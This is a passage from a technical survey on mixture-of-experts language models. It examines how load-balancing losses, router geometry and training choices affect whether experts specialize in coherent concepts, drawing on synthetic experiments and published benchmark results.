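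Something besides equal overall load would have to favor grouping unrelated concepts in the same expert. One possible reason is that concepts that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert's weights. Another is that load is balanced over small batches that contain only one or two subjects.

The shape of the router's decision regions doesn't settle the question either. Under top-1 routing, expert $i$ receives a hidden state $x$ when $(w_i - w_j)\cdot x > 0$ for every other expert $j$, where $w_i$ is the router's weight vector for expert $i$. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) points out that these conditions define a convex cone. So scaling an input by a positive factor leaves its expert unchanged, and an expert that receives two inputs also receives every input on the line segment between them.

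A linear router can group concepts in any way if each concept has a typical hidden state and these states are linearly independent, because it can then give every concept any scores. Linear independence is possible for up to as many concepts as the hidden state has dimensions. With a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the router could group up to 2,048 concepts by subject, alphabetically or at random. So although related concepts are easy to enclose in one cone, the router need not group them together. With more concepts, the geometry starts to rule out some groupings, but it isn't clear that these are the incoherent ones.

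The balancing method may affect which concepts end up together. Balanced assignment and loss-free balancing both move the tokens whose scores drop least, so a surplus chemistry token goes to the expert with the next-highest router score for it. If scores follow meaning, that would often be a related expert. However, the router learns its scores during balancing, so there may be no settled "chemistry expert" for the surplus to come from.

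### Softer balance, several experts per token, overlapping concepts

The count assumed exactly equal loads, one expert per token and concepts that never overlap. Real models break all three assumptions, but this doesn't always help.

Balancing losses tolerate some inequality. Suppose an expert may carry as little as half the average load. A concept then needs only half as many tokens to fill an expert. With 10,000 concepts and 128 experts, the number of single-concept experts can more than double, from 37 to 91. The other 37 of the 128 experts would each carry about 2.1 times the average load, and the effective number of experts would be about 86. The gain in coverage is smaller, since only 26 concepts fill an expert instead of 13. In general, halving the minimum load doubles the number of concepts that can fill an expert, as long as enough experts remain.

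In DeepSeek's comparison, models trained with a balancing loss had some of this freedom, while those trained with the bias had almost none.

Running several experts per token makes the count stricter if concepts don't overlap. A single-concept expert now needs a concept with $p_c \ge k/N$, which in OLMoE was an eighth of all tokens. Concepts above this threshold can still fill at most $\lfloor p_c N \rfloor$ experts, and concepts below it can fill none. With 128 experts, the 10,000 concepts give:

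| Experts per token | Smallest concept that can fill an expert | Single-concept experts | Concepts they serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% of tokens | 37 | 13 |
| 4 | 3.1% of tokens | 23 | 3 |
| 8 | 6.3% of tokens | 13 | 1 |

Routing each token to several experts does let a layer divide tokens by different properties at once. Suppose every token has one of 64 equally common subjects and one of 64 equally common grammatical roles. With 128 experts and two per token, 64 experts can each take a subject and 64 can each take a role. Every expert then processes 1/64 of the tokens, which is its equal share, and all 128 have a clear label. If each token had only a subject, the same layer could cover just 64 concepts, with two experts for each. Overlap between concepts helps because their shares of the tokens add up to two instead of one. The threshold $k/N$ still applies, so a property rarer than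 that cannot fill an expert, however many other properties its tokens have.

Chaudhari and colleagues show how a top-1 layer, which sends each token to one expert, could represent overlapping features without superposition. If at most $a$ features are present in an input, the layer has one expert for each possible set of $a$ features, and each expert needs only enough dimensions for its own set. For 100 features with three present at a time, this takes 161,700 experts. The paper offers the construction as a possibility proof for toy models, and it would be impractical to build, but it shows how quickly the number of experts grows when each one must represent a whole combination of features.

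When a model sends each token to several experts, the combination can also carry information that no single expert carries. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose 4 experts out of 128, so in principle a model could give each of 10,000 concepts its own set of four. The set would then identify the concept exactly, even though every expert is mixed. This is compatible with equal load. However, a person would need to see the whole set to identify the concept, and labels for single experts would be of little use.

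Chaudhari and colleagues prefer to define specialization without mentioning load. In their definition, a specialized expert receives inputs that point along certain feature directions and represents those features with little superposition. An expert with five internal dimensions and five unrelated features could fully meet this definition by giving each feature its own dimension, though it would still count as mixed because it handles more than one.

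### What the router can and cannot see

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router is a linear map. Let $W$ be its weight matrix and $h_i$, $h_j$ the hidden states of two tokens. Their bound on the difference between the tokens' scores is

$$\lVert W h_i - W h_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert W\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert \;+\; \lVert W(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert,$$

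where $\Pi$ keeps only the directions along which the hidden states vary most. The last term is small if nearly all the variation lies in those directions. Two tokens that are close in them then get similar scores and usually the same experts.

The bound does not hold in reverse, because very different tokens can get identical scores. When a router turns 2,048 numbers into 128 scores, differences along at least 1,920 independent directions have no effect on the scores. The paper's plots compare the distance between hidden states with the distance between scores, for pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in five models. The points form a triangle because nearby tokens have nearby scores, while distant tokens can have either nearby or distant ones. Similar hidden states are therefore sufficient but not necessary for similar routing, although the paper's abstract describes them as both. Mixed experts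 can arise this way, since unlike concepts can share an expert without the router having to treat them as alike in any other way.

They then ask what a balancing loss does to $W$. They write each hidden state as a shared part plus an individual part, $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where the $\xi_t$ average to zero, and take the loss to be $\sum_i (P_i - 1/N)^2$. (This is the quadratic loss of *LoRA-Mixer* minus the constant $1/N$.) If all scores are small, softmax is approximately linear:

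$$\mathrm{softmax}(r)_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\big(r_i - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score over experts. Averaging over the batch removes the individual parts, which leaves

$$\sum_i \Big(P_i-\frac1N\Big)^2 \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \Big((W\mu)_i - \overline{W\mu}\Big)^2.$$

The loss is near its minimum only if the part that all tokens share adds the same amount to every expert's score. This changes neither the softmax nor the top-$k$ choice, so once the router is trained to near that minimum, the shared part does not affect routing.

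For example, suppose the shared part adds 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 to the scores of four experts. The mean probabilities are then approximately 32.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 17.5%. The loss pushes the four contributions together until the probabilities are equal. After that, only the individual parts determine where a token goes.

This result is sometimes easy to overread as a proof that balancing mixes concepts. If concept $c$ has a typical hidden state that gives expert $i$ the score $s_{c,i}$, the condition on $\mu$ becomes

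$$\sum_c p_c\, s_{c,i} = \text{the same value for every expert } i.$$

In the eight-concept example, suppose each concept gives its own expert a score of $\varepsilon/p_c$, for some small $\varepsilon$, and gives the other experts zero. The sum is then $\varepsilon$ for all eight experts, and the simplified loss is near its minimum. But top-1 routing sends every concept to its own expert, with loads from 36.8% down to 4.6%. The simplified loss misses this imbalance because it depends on average probabilities, not on how many tokens each expert receives. The usual loss would also be at its uniform-use value of 1, but its gradient contains the load shares $f_i$ and would keep pushing tokens away from the busiest expert.

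Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect only a partial effect in practice, because training also has to predict text. They looked for it in gpt-oss-20b, which they say was trained with the AdamW optimizer and a balancing loss. In its deeper layers, the hidden states of a text's tokens become more alike, but after layer 11 the router's scores do not, and the router responds less to the direction that the tokens share most strongly. In Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained with the Muon optimizer and no balancing loss, they found no sign that the router suppresses this direction.

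The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Hidden states in Trinity-Mini-Base do not grow more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress. Another pair of models fits the same pattern. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, trained with AdamW and a balancing loss, shows the suppression, while Moonlight-16B-A3B, which has the same architecture but was trained with Muon and no balancing loss, does not. The optimizer and the loss change together in both comparisons. There is also a simpler reason to expect no suppression in models that use a per-expert bias, because the bias can cancel a constant advantage without any change to the router's weights. Separating these explanations would take models that differ in one factor at a time.

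The same mechanism suggests why experts might fail to specialize when batches lack variety, since the shared part then changes from batch to batch.

### How hard the resulting patterns are to read

If hidden states determine which experts are used, expert use is only as easy to interpret as the hidden states are. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give several cases in which the pattern of expert use is not what one would expect.

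One experiment ran 60 language models' written solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions through three mixture-of-experts models. Each text's expert list was the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. The overlap between two texts was the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. Solutions to the same question by different language models overlapped by about 60%. Solutions to different questions by the same language model overlapped about as much, and repeated solutions to one question by one language model overlapped far more. The 60% compares the experts that one mixture-of-experts model used for two texts, not the experts of two mixture-of-experts models.

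The finding counts against the idea that experts track the mathematical problem, because authorship mattered as much as the question did. It is weaker evidence about broader subjects, since all the texts were solutions to competition problems. The comparison between conditions is more informative than the 60% figure, which means little without a baseline. If a text used all experts equally, 80% of them would account for 80% of use, and two such lists drawn at random would overlap by 67%.

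The experts a word activates can also depend on its context. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in an everyday sentence and a programming sentence in the first layer, with less overlap in later layers. Labeling an expert by the words that reach it might therefore work near the input and fail deeper in the model.

In the last layers of the same model, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model was processing them. To see how much the unused experts mattered, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's loss rose by less than 10% across four topics on prompts alone, but it rose substantially on prompts followed by the model's answers. Expert use on the two texts also diverged once the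 model started generating text.

They suspect the cause is the format of gpt-oss's answers, which open with nearly the same words whatever the question, so the last layers prepare the same output. Removing the special formatting around the prompt reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5-21B, which doesn't produce such reasoning, didn't show a comparable effect. Repeating an input up to 12 times strengthened the direction that its tokens share and pushed unrelated texts toward the same experts in other models as well. This overlap, like the lopsided loads on mathematical text, is compatible with balanced training.

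Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also compared pairs of queries in another model, Ling-mini, including the same concept explained in plain and in mathematical language. Within every pair, the two queries used almost the same experts during the prompt. During the answer, some pairs continued to use similar experts while others diverged sharply, and expert use during the prompt did not predict which pairs would diverge. Labeling experts from prompts alone could therefore miss much of what they do.

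### Balanced and distinct at the same time

In *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) add two losses that make experts more distinct and argue that both are compatible with balanced loads.

Their specialization loss compares the experts that run on the same token. Let $z_e$ be the internal activations of expert $e$, just before its final weight matrix. For each token and layer, the loss adds

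$$\sum_{e \ne v} \cos(z_e, z_v)^2$$

over all pairs of active experts. It is zero when the activations are at right angles. The cosine between two experts' activations also equals the cosine between the training updates of their final matrices. Both experts receive the same error signal from the layer's output, and each update is that signal multiplied by the expert's own activations. Pushing activations apart therefore pushes the updates apart, and the experts learn different things from the token.

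The coupling loss rewards high products of routing probabilities, $s_e^{(\ell)}\, s_v^{(\ell+1)}$, for the strongest pairs of experts in neighboring layers. The router then concentrates its probability on a few experts, and tokens follow more consistent paths through the model.

Neither loss has a term for concepts. The specialization loss penalizes two experts for doing the same work on one token, but it doesn't penalize one expert for handling ten unrelated subjects. Two experts that never run on the same token could even be identical without penalty.

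The losses improve prediction a little. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 64 experts, four of them active per token, perplexity was 12.50 with ordinary balancing, 12.44 with the specialization loss added, 12.33 with the coupling loss added and 12.27 with both. Adding only the z-loss, a standard term that stabilizes the router, also gave 12.33. When both runs had the z-loss, the two new losses lowered perplexity from 12.33 to 12.17, or 1.3%. The paper's headline gain of up to about 2.7% matches comparisons in which the improved run has the z-loss and the baseline doesn't. In models that follow DeepSeek's design, with one expert that runs on every token, the gain was under 1% when both runs had the z-loss. Perplexity doesn't measure whether any expert has become easier to label.

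Hu and colleagues also prove that specialization can reinforce itself. For a layer that blends its experts' losses $\ell_e$ with routing probabilities $g_e$, the blended loss is $L = \sum_e g_e \ell_e$, and its derivative with respect to expert $e$'s score is $g_e(\ell_e - L)$. Training therefore raises the score of any expert whose loss is below $L$. An expert that receives mostly tokens on which it is already the best then improves further on those tokens. The proof defines an expert's region as the set of tokens where it has the lowest loss, so a region may be chemistry alone or both chemistry and French. If balancing assigns an expert such a mixture early in training, the same feedback could entrench it.

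The claim that the specialization loss is compatible with equal load assumes top-1 routing. The claim is that a batch's hidden states can always be divided into $N$ disjoint convex regions with equally many tokens in each. The proof sorts the hidden states $x$ by $a\cdot x$ for an arbitrary direction $a$ and cuts the sorted list into $N$ equal blocks, so each expert gets a slab of the space.

The proof is correct, but the paper concludes more from it than it shows. With one expert per token, there are no pairs of active experts, so the specialization loss is zero regardless of what the experts compute. The proof also doesn't use orthogonality or construct a router. A purely linear router produces cones rather than slabs, but adding a constant to each expert's score would fix this.

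More importantly, the regions need not correspond to any concept. Suppose that by luck the chosen direction lines up all 1,024 tokens of the eight-concept example in order of concept. The eight slabs of 128 tokens then contain:

| Slab | Tokens by concept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 128 of concept 1 |
| 2 | 128 of concept 1 |
| 3 | 121 of concept 1, 7 of concept 2 |
| 4 | 128 of concept 2 |
| 5 | 53 of concept 2, 75 of concept 3 |
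| 6 | 51 of concept 3, 77 of concept 4 |
| 7 | 17 of concept 4, 75 of concept 5, 36 of concept 6 |
| 8 | 27 of concept 6, 54 of concept 7, 47 of concept 8 |

Every condition of the proposition holds, and five of the eight experts are mixed, exactly as many as the count requires. With an arbitrary direction, all eight would probably be mixed. The proposition allows the boundaries to fall anywhere, but the conflict with balancing arises only when concepts of fixed frequency determine where the boundaries should be.

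Hu and colleagues also show, by constructing an example, that the coupling loss can reach its minimum under perfectly equal loads. The first token goes to some set of $k$ experts, the next token to the same set shifted by one place, and so on around the list. The loads are equal and each token's routing is completely decisive. But the routing depends only on each token's position in the batch, so the experts in this example have no specialty.

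## Synthetic data in which the true groups are known

Nobody knows the right way to divide ordinary text among experts, so it's hard to say whether a mixed expert is a failure of training or a sensible result. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating data from groups they define and then checking how those groups are divided among the experts.

### How experts come to divide groups

In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) built a task with four equally common groups. Each example consists of four vectors in random order. One marks the group, one carries the label (+1 or −1) along a direction specific to that group, one is a decoy that points along another group's label direction, and one is noise. They prove that a single expert of the kind they used gets at least 12.5% of examples wrong when the decoy is as strong as the label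 vector. Such an expert processes each vector separately, so it can't use the group marker to tell the label vector from the decoy.

They then trained eight experts with top-1 routing and no balancing loss. The router starts with its weights at zero and adds random noise to the scores, so at first each expert gets about an eighth of the examples. Each expert's random starting weights line up best with one group's label direction. The experts cube their responses to the input, which makes this small initial advantage grow quickly, and each expert soon becomes good at one group and poor at the others. The router then learns to recognize the group markers and sends each group to an expert that is good at it.

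Accuracy averaged 99.46% over ten runs. In one run with perfect accuracy, four experts each received one whole group and the other four received none. In another, two experts split one group about two to one. Linear experts, which lack the cubing step, averaged 92.99% and mixed the groups heavily.

The eight experts could have been used equally without mixing groups, since each group could fill exactly two of them. Chen and colleagues tried a balancing loss on this data only with linear experts. Accuracy rose in two of the four versions of the task and fell in the other two, always by less than a point, so the loss did not make up for the linear experts' inability to specialize. The cubing experts' success without a balancing loss is weaker evidence than it looks. Every expert's update was scaled to the same size, so an expert with more examples didn't learn faster, which removed the feedback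 that causes collapse.

They also ran a small test on real text with unequal groups. Four experts classified short English, French and Russian texts as positive or negative, and only 18% of the texts were Russian. One expert's texts were 99.8% English and another's were 91% French. The other two received mixtures and together handled 95% of the Russian texts. With exactly equal loads, the counting result would also allow two single-language experts and require two mixed ones. But the loads ranged from 17% to 33%, and they don't mention a balancing loss when describing this test, so the match may be a coincidence.

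### Turning up the penalty

In the most direct test, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026, *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*) varied the strength of a balancing penalty on data with six known groups. To generate each data point, they picked a group at random and drew ten numbers scattered around that group's center. The answer is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, with weights specific to the group. The nearest centers are eight standard deviations apart, so the groups barely overlap.

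They fitted 16 experts to 10,000 such points. Expert $i$ has a center $\mu_i$, its own weights for predicting the answer, and a mixing weight $\pi_i$, which is the share of the data that the model expects from it. The router is a softmax over the scores

$$\langle x, \mu_i\rangle + b_i, \qquad b_i = \log \pi_i - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_i\rVert^2.$$

The mixing weight therefore acts as a bias on the router's score. Loss-free balancing uses such a bias to cancel differences in frequency, while here training can fit the bias to those differences. Every expert contributes to every prediction, unlike in top-k routing.

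The penalty is $\lambda \sum_i \bar\rho_i \log(16\,\bar\rho_i)$, where $\bar\rho_i$ is the router's average probability for expert $i$. It is zero when the router uses all experts equally on average. A run counted as a success if the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the fitted and true distributions on new data was at most 0.02 at each of the last three checks.

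The six groups were equally common in one version of the data and had skewed frequencies in the other (38.9%, 25.7%, 16.9%, 11.2%, 7.4% and 0.0001%). The skewed training set should contain only 0.01 points from the last group on average, so it effectively has five groups. The most common of these is only about five times as common as the least common, a mild skew compared with the frequencies of concepts in text.

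| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Effective number of experts, equal groups | Effective number of experts, skewed groups | Success rate, equal groups | Success rate, skewed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 3.79 | | |
| 0 | 6.09 | 3.82 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 and above | higher still | higher still | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.45 |

Without the penalty, the effective number of experts matches the number of true groups almost exactly, even though 16 experts were available. A light penalty spreads the load over more experts with no visible harm, but a heavy one makes most runs fail. Each success rate comes from only 20 runs, so differences among the heavier penalties mean little, but a fall from 20 successes to nine or fewer is too large to be chance.

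Each expert has a single center and a fixed spread, so one that served two groups eight standard deviations apart would fit both badly. The additional experts used in the successful runs at weight 0.1 therefore almost certainly shared groups that already had an expert, rather than mixing separate groups.

This kind of splitting need not worsen the fit, because two identical experts that share a group reproduce it exactly. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (2024) reports something similar with five experts and three groups of tasks, where noise in the routing evened out the load between two experts that served the same group. In the data with six equal groups, three experts for each of four groups and two for each of the others would give an effective number of 15.4 with no mixed experts. The penalty would fall to 0.017λ, from 0.98λ when only six experts are used. For the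 skewed data, a similar split gives 15.9. Nearly uniform use is therefore compatible with a perfect fit here, so the heavy penalty must have worsened the results by making a good solution harder to reach.

The experts' starting positions may explain how the penalty reduces success. Their centers start at random points drawn from the data, so with six equal groups, on average about one group per run starts with a single expert. That expert should handle a sixth of the data, 2.7 times its equal share, and the penalty pushes its points toward experts placed in other groups. In about 30% of runs, at least one group starts with no expert. Training without the penalty evidently recovered from this, since all 20 runs succeeded, but the penalty may interfere with the recovery. Candocia and colleagues didn't test either explanation. They say only that encouraging uniform use can reduce success within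 their training budget.

The harmful penalties were also large by the standards of language models. If a model uses six of its 16 experts equally and the rest not at all, the usual balancing loss at a weight of 0.01 would add about 0.017 to the loss, while the penalty adds 0.098 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.39 at 0.4. The comparison is rough because the two models' main losses measure different things, but it suggests that the result is weak evidence about the lighter balancing losses in common use.

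### Removing the surplus experts

Candocia and colleagues also tested whether the surplus experts could be deleted after training. They kept the $k$ experts with the largest mixing weights, rescaled those weights to add up to one, and measured the prediction error without retraining. Models trained without the penalty reached their best accuracy with about as many experts as there were groups, while those trained with a strong penalty needed nearly all 16.

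Surplus experts help at the start of training. In a separate sweep over 2 to 50 groups, with no penalty, training rarely succeeded when the number of experts equaled the number of groups $m$. It began to succeed reliably at around $m \log m$ experts, which is about 11 for six groups. That is roughly the number of random starting centers needed to place at least one in every group. With free mixing weights, the model gradually stops using the surplus experts once every group has an expert. A balancing penalty keeps all the experts in use, so the model needs the surplus at inference too.

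This doesn't mean that balanced models hold more knowledge. If three experts are copies, deleting two would be harmless as long as the third took over their share. But pruning by mixing weight can't identify copies, and when all the weights are similar, it may delete every expert for one group while keeping three for another. Merging similar experts might shrink the balanced models much further. The reported errors are also averages over all 20 runs, including the failed ones, so some of the gap may come from poor fits rather than duplication.

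### When balancing restores the right division

Balancing should help when the imbalance is unrelated to how common the groups are. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, trained two linear experts on a curve that follows one line for negative inputs and another for positive inputs. Each line covers half of the input range, so the router should use both experts equally. Kiselev then added a fixed bias toward one expert to the router.

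With no penalty, or a very small one, the favored expert took nearly all the inputs and had to approximate both lines at once. Above a threshold, a stronger penalty reduced both the imbalance and the prediction error. Such a threshold would be expected if collapse reinforces itself. In Kiselev's simplified theory, choosing an expert raises its score by an amount proportional to $a$, and all scores decay at a rate $\gamma$. The softmax temperature $T$ controls how strongly the router favors the higher-scoring expert. Equal use of two experts is stable only if $a \le 2\gamma T$. When $a$ is larger, a tiny advantage decides which expert dominates, and a similarly small push the other way won't undo it.

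In both experiments, the penalty made expert use more uniform. This helped when uniform use matched the true groups and a bias had disturbed it, but hurt when training without the penalty already found the true groups. A balancing penalty does not distinguish between these cases.

### Labeled groups that experts divide differently

The groups that people label may not be the ones most useful to a model. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, used 350,000 hand-drawn sketches, 70,000 each of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. One network compresses each sketch to 32 numbers, which the router uses to choose experts and the experts use to reconstruct the sketch. The loss includes a balancing term, the sum of squared deviations from uniform expert use, with a weight of 200, and a term with a weight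 of 400 that pushes the router to choose one expert decisively for each sketch. The groups were equally frequent, and the paper lists unequal frequencies as an open question.

Learned routing had its lowest reconstruction error, about 15.7, with seven active experts. When the researchers assigned each class to its own expert, the error was 16.6. That setup used only five experts, so some of the gain from learned routing may come from the additional capacity.

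The model learned to divide the sketches by how they looked. With five active experts, one specialized in faces and cats, and cats drawn to look like faces went to it. This expert is mixed according to the labels, but its sketches share an obvious feature. With 23 active experts, different experts handled pencils drawn at different angles. Some experts were still mixed, and a small random sample of the sketches sent to one of them contained cats, faces, snowflakes and a pencil.

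The study also found that a single expert trained on all five classes had an error of 24.0, while one trained on the same number of sketches from one class had an average error of 18.4. An expert of this size does better on a single class, which creates an incentive to separate the classes during training when there are enough experts.

Even with a balancing weight of 200, roughly half of the experts stayed inactive. Nikolic and colleagues suspect that the initialization or the early stage of training is the cause. Their counts of seven and 23 include only active experts, so these models used their experts less equally than the balancing term would suggest.

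### More features than experts

Chaudhari and colleagues studied superposition in toy models with fewer experts than features. Each input is a list of up to 100 features, which an expert must compress into a few numbers and then rebuild. In every run, each feature is present with the same probability, independently of the others. In some runs the features differ in importance, so errors on some of them count for more.

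With 20 features, three experts with two dimensions each represented a total of eight features, while an ordinary network with six dimensions represented ten. Features in different experts couldn't interfere with one another, so the mixture had less superposition. With 100 features and a fixed total of 20 dimensions, superposition fell as the number of experts rose from 4 to 20. The ordinary network reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every feature frequency tested, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose.

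Several features shared an expert in most of these runs, and which of them got a clean representation depended on their importance. In one test, the router initially sent five features to each of four experts. The expert that started with the five most important features represented four of them cleanly, while the other experts represented none of theirs that way. When all features were equally important, every expert superposed all of its features.

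It is unclear how much balancing contributed. The paper reports using a balancing loss in the runs on how representations change with frequency and importance. For the comparison with ordinary networks, it says in one place that the loss was added and in another that it was deliberately left out, and its list of limitations says that the models had no such loss. No experiment varies the strength of the loss. Several features are usually present at once, so there is also no single correct way to divide the inputs among experts.

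### The combination nobody has tested

None of these experiments combines a balancing term with unequal groups that are mostly too rare to fill an expert.

| Experiment | True groups | Experts | Balancing term | Group frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, synthetic | 4 | 8 | only with linear experts | equal |
| Chen and colleagues, languages | 3 | 4 | not stated | mildly skewed |
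| Candocia and colleagues | 6, or 5 in practice | 16 | weight varied | equal or mildly skewed |
| Kiselev | 2 | 2 | weight varied | equal |
| Nikolic and colleagues | 5 | 1 to 23 active | fixed weight | equal |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | 2 to 100 features | 2 to 20 | in some runs | equal |

Candocia and colleagues come closest to the right design, but they use 16 experts for at most six groups, so their balancing penalty mainly splits groups among several experts. In another experiment, they fit four experts to six equally common groups without a balancing penalty. Every run failed because four linear experts can't represent six groups.

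The routing testbed of Falke and colleagues could close the gap with a small change. If the frequencies of its eight languages were proportional to 1/rank instead of equal, the two most common languages could together fill at most 16 of the 32 experts. None of the other six would be common enough to fill even one, so at least half of the experts would have to mix languages. Including some closely related languages would also show whether languages that share an expert are similar.

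## Language models trained without the balancing loss or with a weaker one

Unlike the synthetic data, ordinary text contains groups of very unequal size, most of them too rare to fill an expert. But these groups are not known in advance, so researchers who remove or weaken the balancing loss in a language model have to judge the result indirectly, usually by how well the model predicts text or answers test questions.

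### Pretraining without the loss

In 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an OLMoE-style model with the usual balancing loss at a weight of 0.01 and an otherwise identical model without it. The model with the loss predicted both training and validation text better after only a few billion tokens. They did not try other weights.

The OLMoE paper also plots which experts the first mixture-of-experts layer used without the balancing loss. At first, a single expert received every token. Later, a second expert took some of them, and the other experts received almost none, so the effective number of experts in that layer was at most about 2. The final OLMoE sends each token to eight experts, so at least eight must be in use. The plot therefore probably shows either a test model with one expert per token or only each token's first choice. If it shows first choices, the collapse was milder than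 it looks.

The first layer may also be the worst case. Hernanz lists several recent models whose lowest mixture-of-experts layers were the hardest to balance, and notes that routing in OLMoE's first layer settled much later than in its other layers. The difference in prediction is better evidence than the plot because it reflects the whole model.

The unbalanced model recovered a little. Muennighoff and colleagues kept computing the balancing loss without training on it. The loss jumped at the start, then fell slowly over the next few billion tokens. This fits the theory that collapse is temporary but lasts a very long time. It's unclear whether the model would have caught up over the 5.1 trillion tokens used to train the final OLMoE.

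The optimizer may also affect how evenly experts are used. Hernanz describes a 500-million-parameter model that another team trained on mathematical text with no balancing at all. Under AdamW, expert use became unbalanced, while under Muon it stayed more even over the first 1,000 steps, except in the first layer. Muon updates each expert by the same amount however many tokens it receives, which should weaken the feedback that causes collapse. The evidence is weak because there was only one run per optimizer, but it suggests that the OLMoE result might not carry over fully to the many recent models trained with Muon.

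### A gap of a third of a point

Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, trained a smaller model with a balancing loss weight of 0.001 and again without the loss, and saw almost no difference in its average score on ten benchmarks. The model had 925 million parameters, 290 million of them active per token. It had 64 experts per layer, four of them chosen for each token, and a shared expert that processed every token. They trained both versions on 50 billion tokens of web text and tested them without giving worked examples.

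| Benchmark | Without the loss | With the loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 46.85 | 56.94 | +10.09 |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.33 | 30.55 | +2.22 |
| HellaSwag | 45.63 | 47.78 | +2.15 |
| SIQA | 38.69 | 39.87 | +1.18 |
| PIQA | 68.88 | 69.53 | +0.65 |
| WinoGrande | 52.49 | 52.80 | +0.31 |
| MNLI | 34.58 | 34.39 | −0.19 |
| RACE | 30.72 | 30.33 | −0.39 |
| LAMBADA | 33.44 | 32.70 | −0.74 |
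| WNLI | 50.70 | 40.85 | −9.85 |
| Published average | 44.66 | 45.02 | +0.36 |

The average gap of 0.36 points means almost nothing, because differences of about ten points on WNLI and BoolQ nearly cancel. WNLI has only 71 questions, so the model with the loss got seven fewer right, which could easily happen by chance. On BoolQ, the model without the loss did worse than random guessing would on yes-or-no questions. The published average also leaves out ARC-Challenge, and including it would raise the gap to 0.54 points.

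The HellaSwag result is more informative because that benchmark has about 10,000 questions and the scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing. The balancing loss raised the score by about two points, and by about three in Cheng and colleagues' own design, in which each chosen expert uses only its most active neurons. This is modest evidence that balancing improves a model of this size, though the scores don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

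The scores also can't show whether routing collapsed. A collapsed layer would still run the shared expert and four others on every token, and a small model might do nearly as well on these benchmarks with only those five. When Cheng and colleagues kept the balancing loss and doubled the experts per token from four to eight, the average score rose by only 0.41, so scores on these benchmarks evidently depend only weakly on how many experts a model uses.

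### How weak the loss can be

The strength of the balancing loss seems to matter little until it gets very small. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, weights that differed by a factor of 100 gave nearly the same perplexity. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports something similar for weights of 0.0001 and 0.01, with and without a per-expert bias, in models with up to 1,024 experts. The weaker loss without the bias performed worst at every model scale, and its loads were also more uneven.

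Adding the bias made models with many experts worse. *Slicing and Dicing* suggests that an earlier study may have needed the bias only because its models dropped tokens when an expert was full, so uneven loads directly harmed the models. If a model drops no tokens, a moderate balancing loss may be enough.

*DeepSeekMoE* follows the same reasoning. It gives its balancing loss on individual experts a small weight, just enough to prevent collapse, and its loss on groups of experts a larger weight.

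Weakening the balancing loss a hundredfold produced no clear gain in prediction in these experiments, which suggests that the usual loss doesn't block a kind of specialization that helps prediction a lot. The loss could still harm interpretability, since a model might predict equally well whether its experts match concepts or mix them.

### Balancing during fine-tuning

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that the balancing loss harms models later, when developers adapt a pretrained model to particular tasks. They describe a feedback loop in which the loss sends tokens to unsuitable experts, so the experts learn from similar tokens and become more alike. The router then distinguishes less between experts and its choices become more uniform, which makes the experts still more alike.

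To break the loop, they add two losses to the balancing loss. The orthogonality loss compares the outputs of experts that run on the same token. If experts $i$ and $j$ produce the outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$, it penalizes the part of $o_i$ that lies along $o_j$:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i\neq j}\left\lVert \frac{\langle o_i, o_j\rangle}{\langle o_j, o_j\rangle}\,o_j\right\rVert^2 .$$

It is zero when the outputs are at right angles. The specialization loss of Hu and colleagues does nearly the same with the experts' internal activations.

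The variance loss acts on the router. With $s_{i,t}$ the mixing weight of expert $i$ on token $t$ and $\bar s_i$ its average over the batch, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t\sum_i (s_{i,t}-\bar s_i)^2 ,$$

so training lowers it by making the weights vary more from token to token. If an expert has a weight of 0.5 on each of two tokens, its squared deviations add up to 0. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 they add up to 0.32, while the average stays at 0.5. The router can therefore become more decisive without changing how much total weight each expert gets.

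Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of about 16 billion parameters with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Each of the three losses had a weight of 0.001. The table gives the mean accuracy over their 11 benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| Model | Balancing loss | Bias | Balancing loss plus the two new losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 24.8 | 26.4 | 32.9 |
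| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 34.5 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 44.3 | 42.9 | 48.7 |

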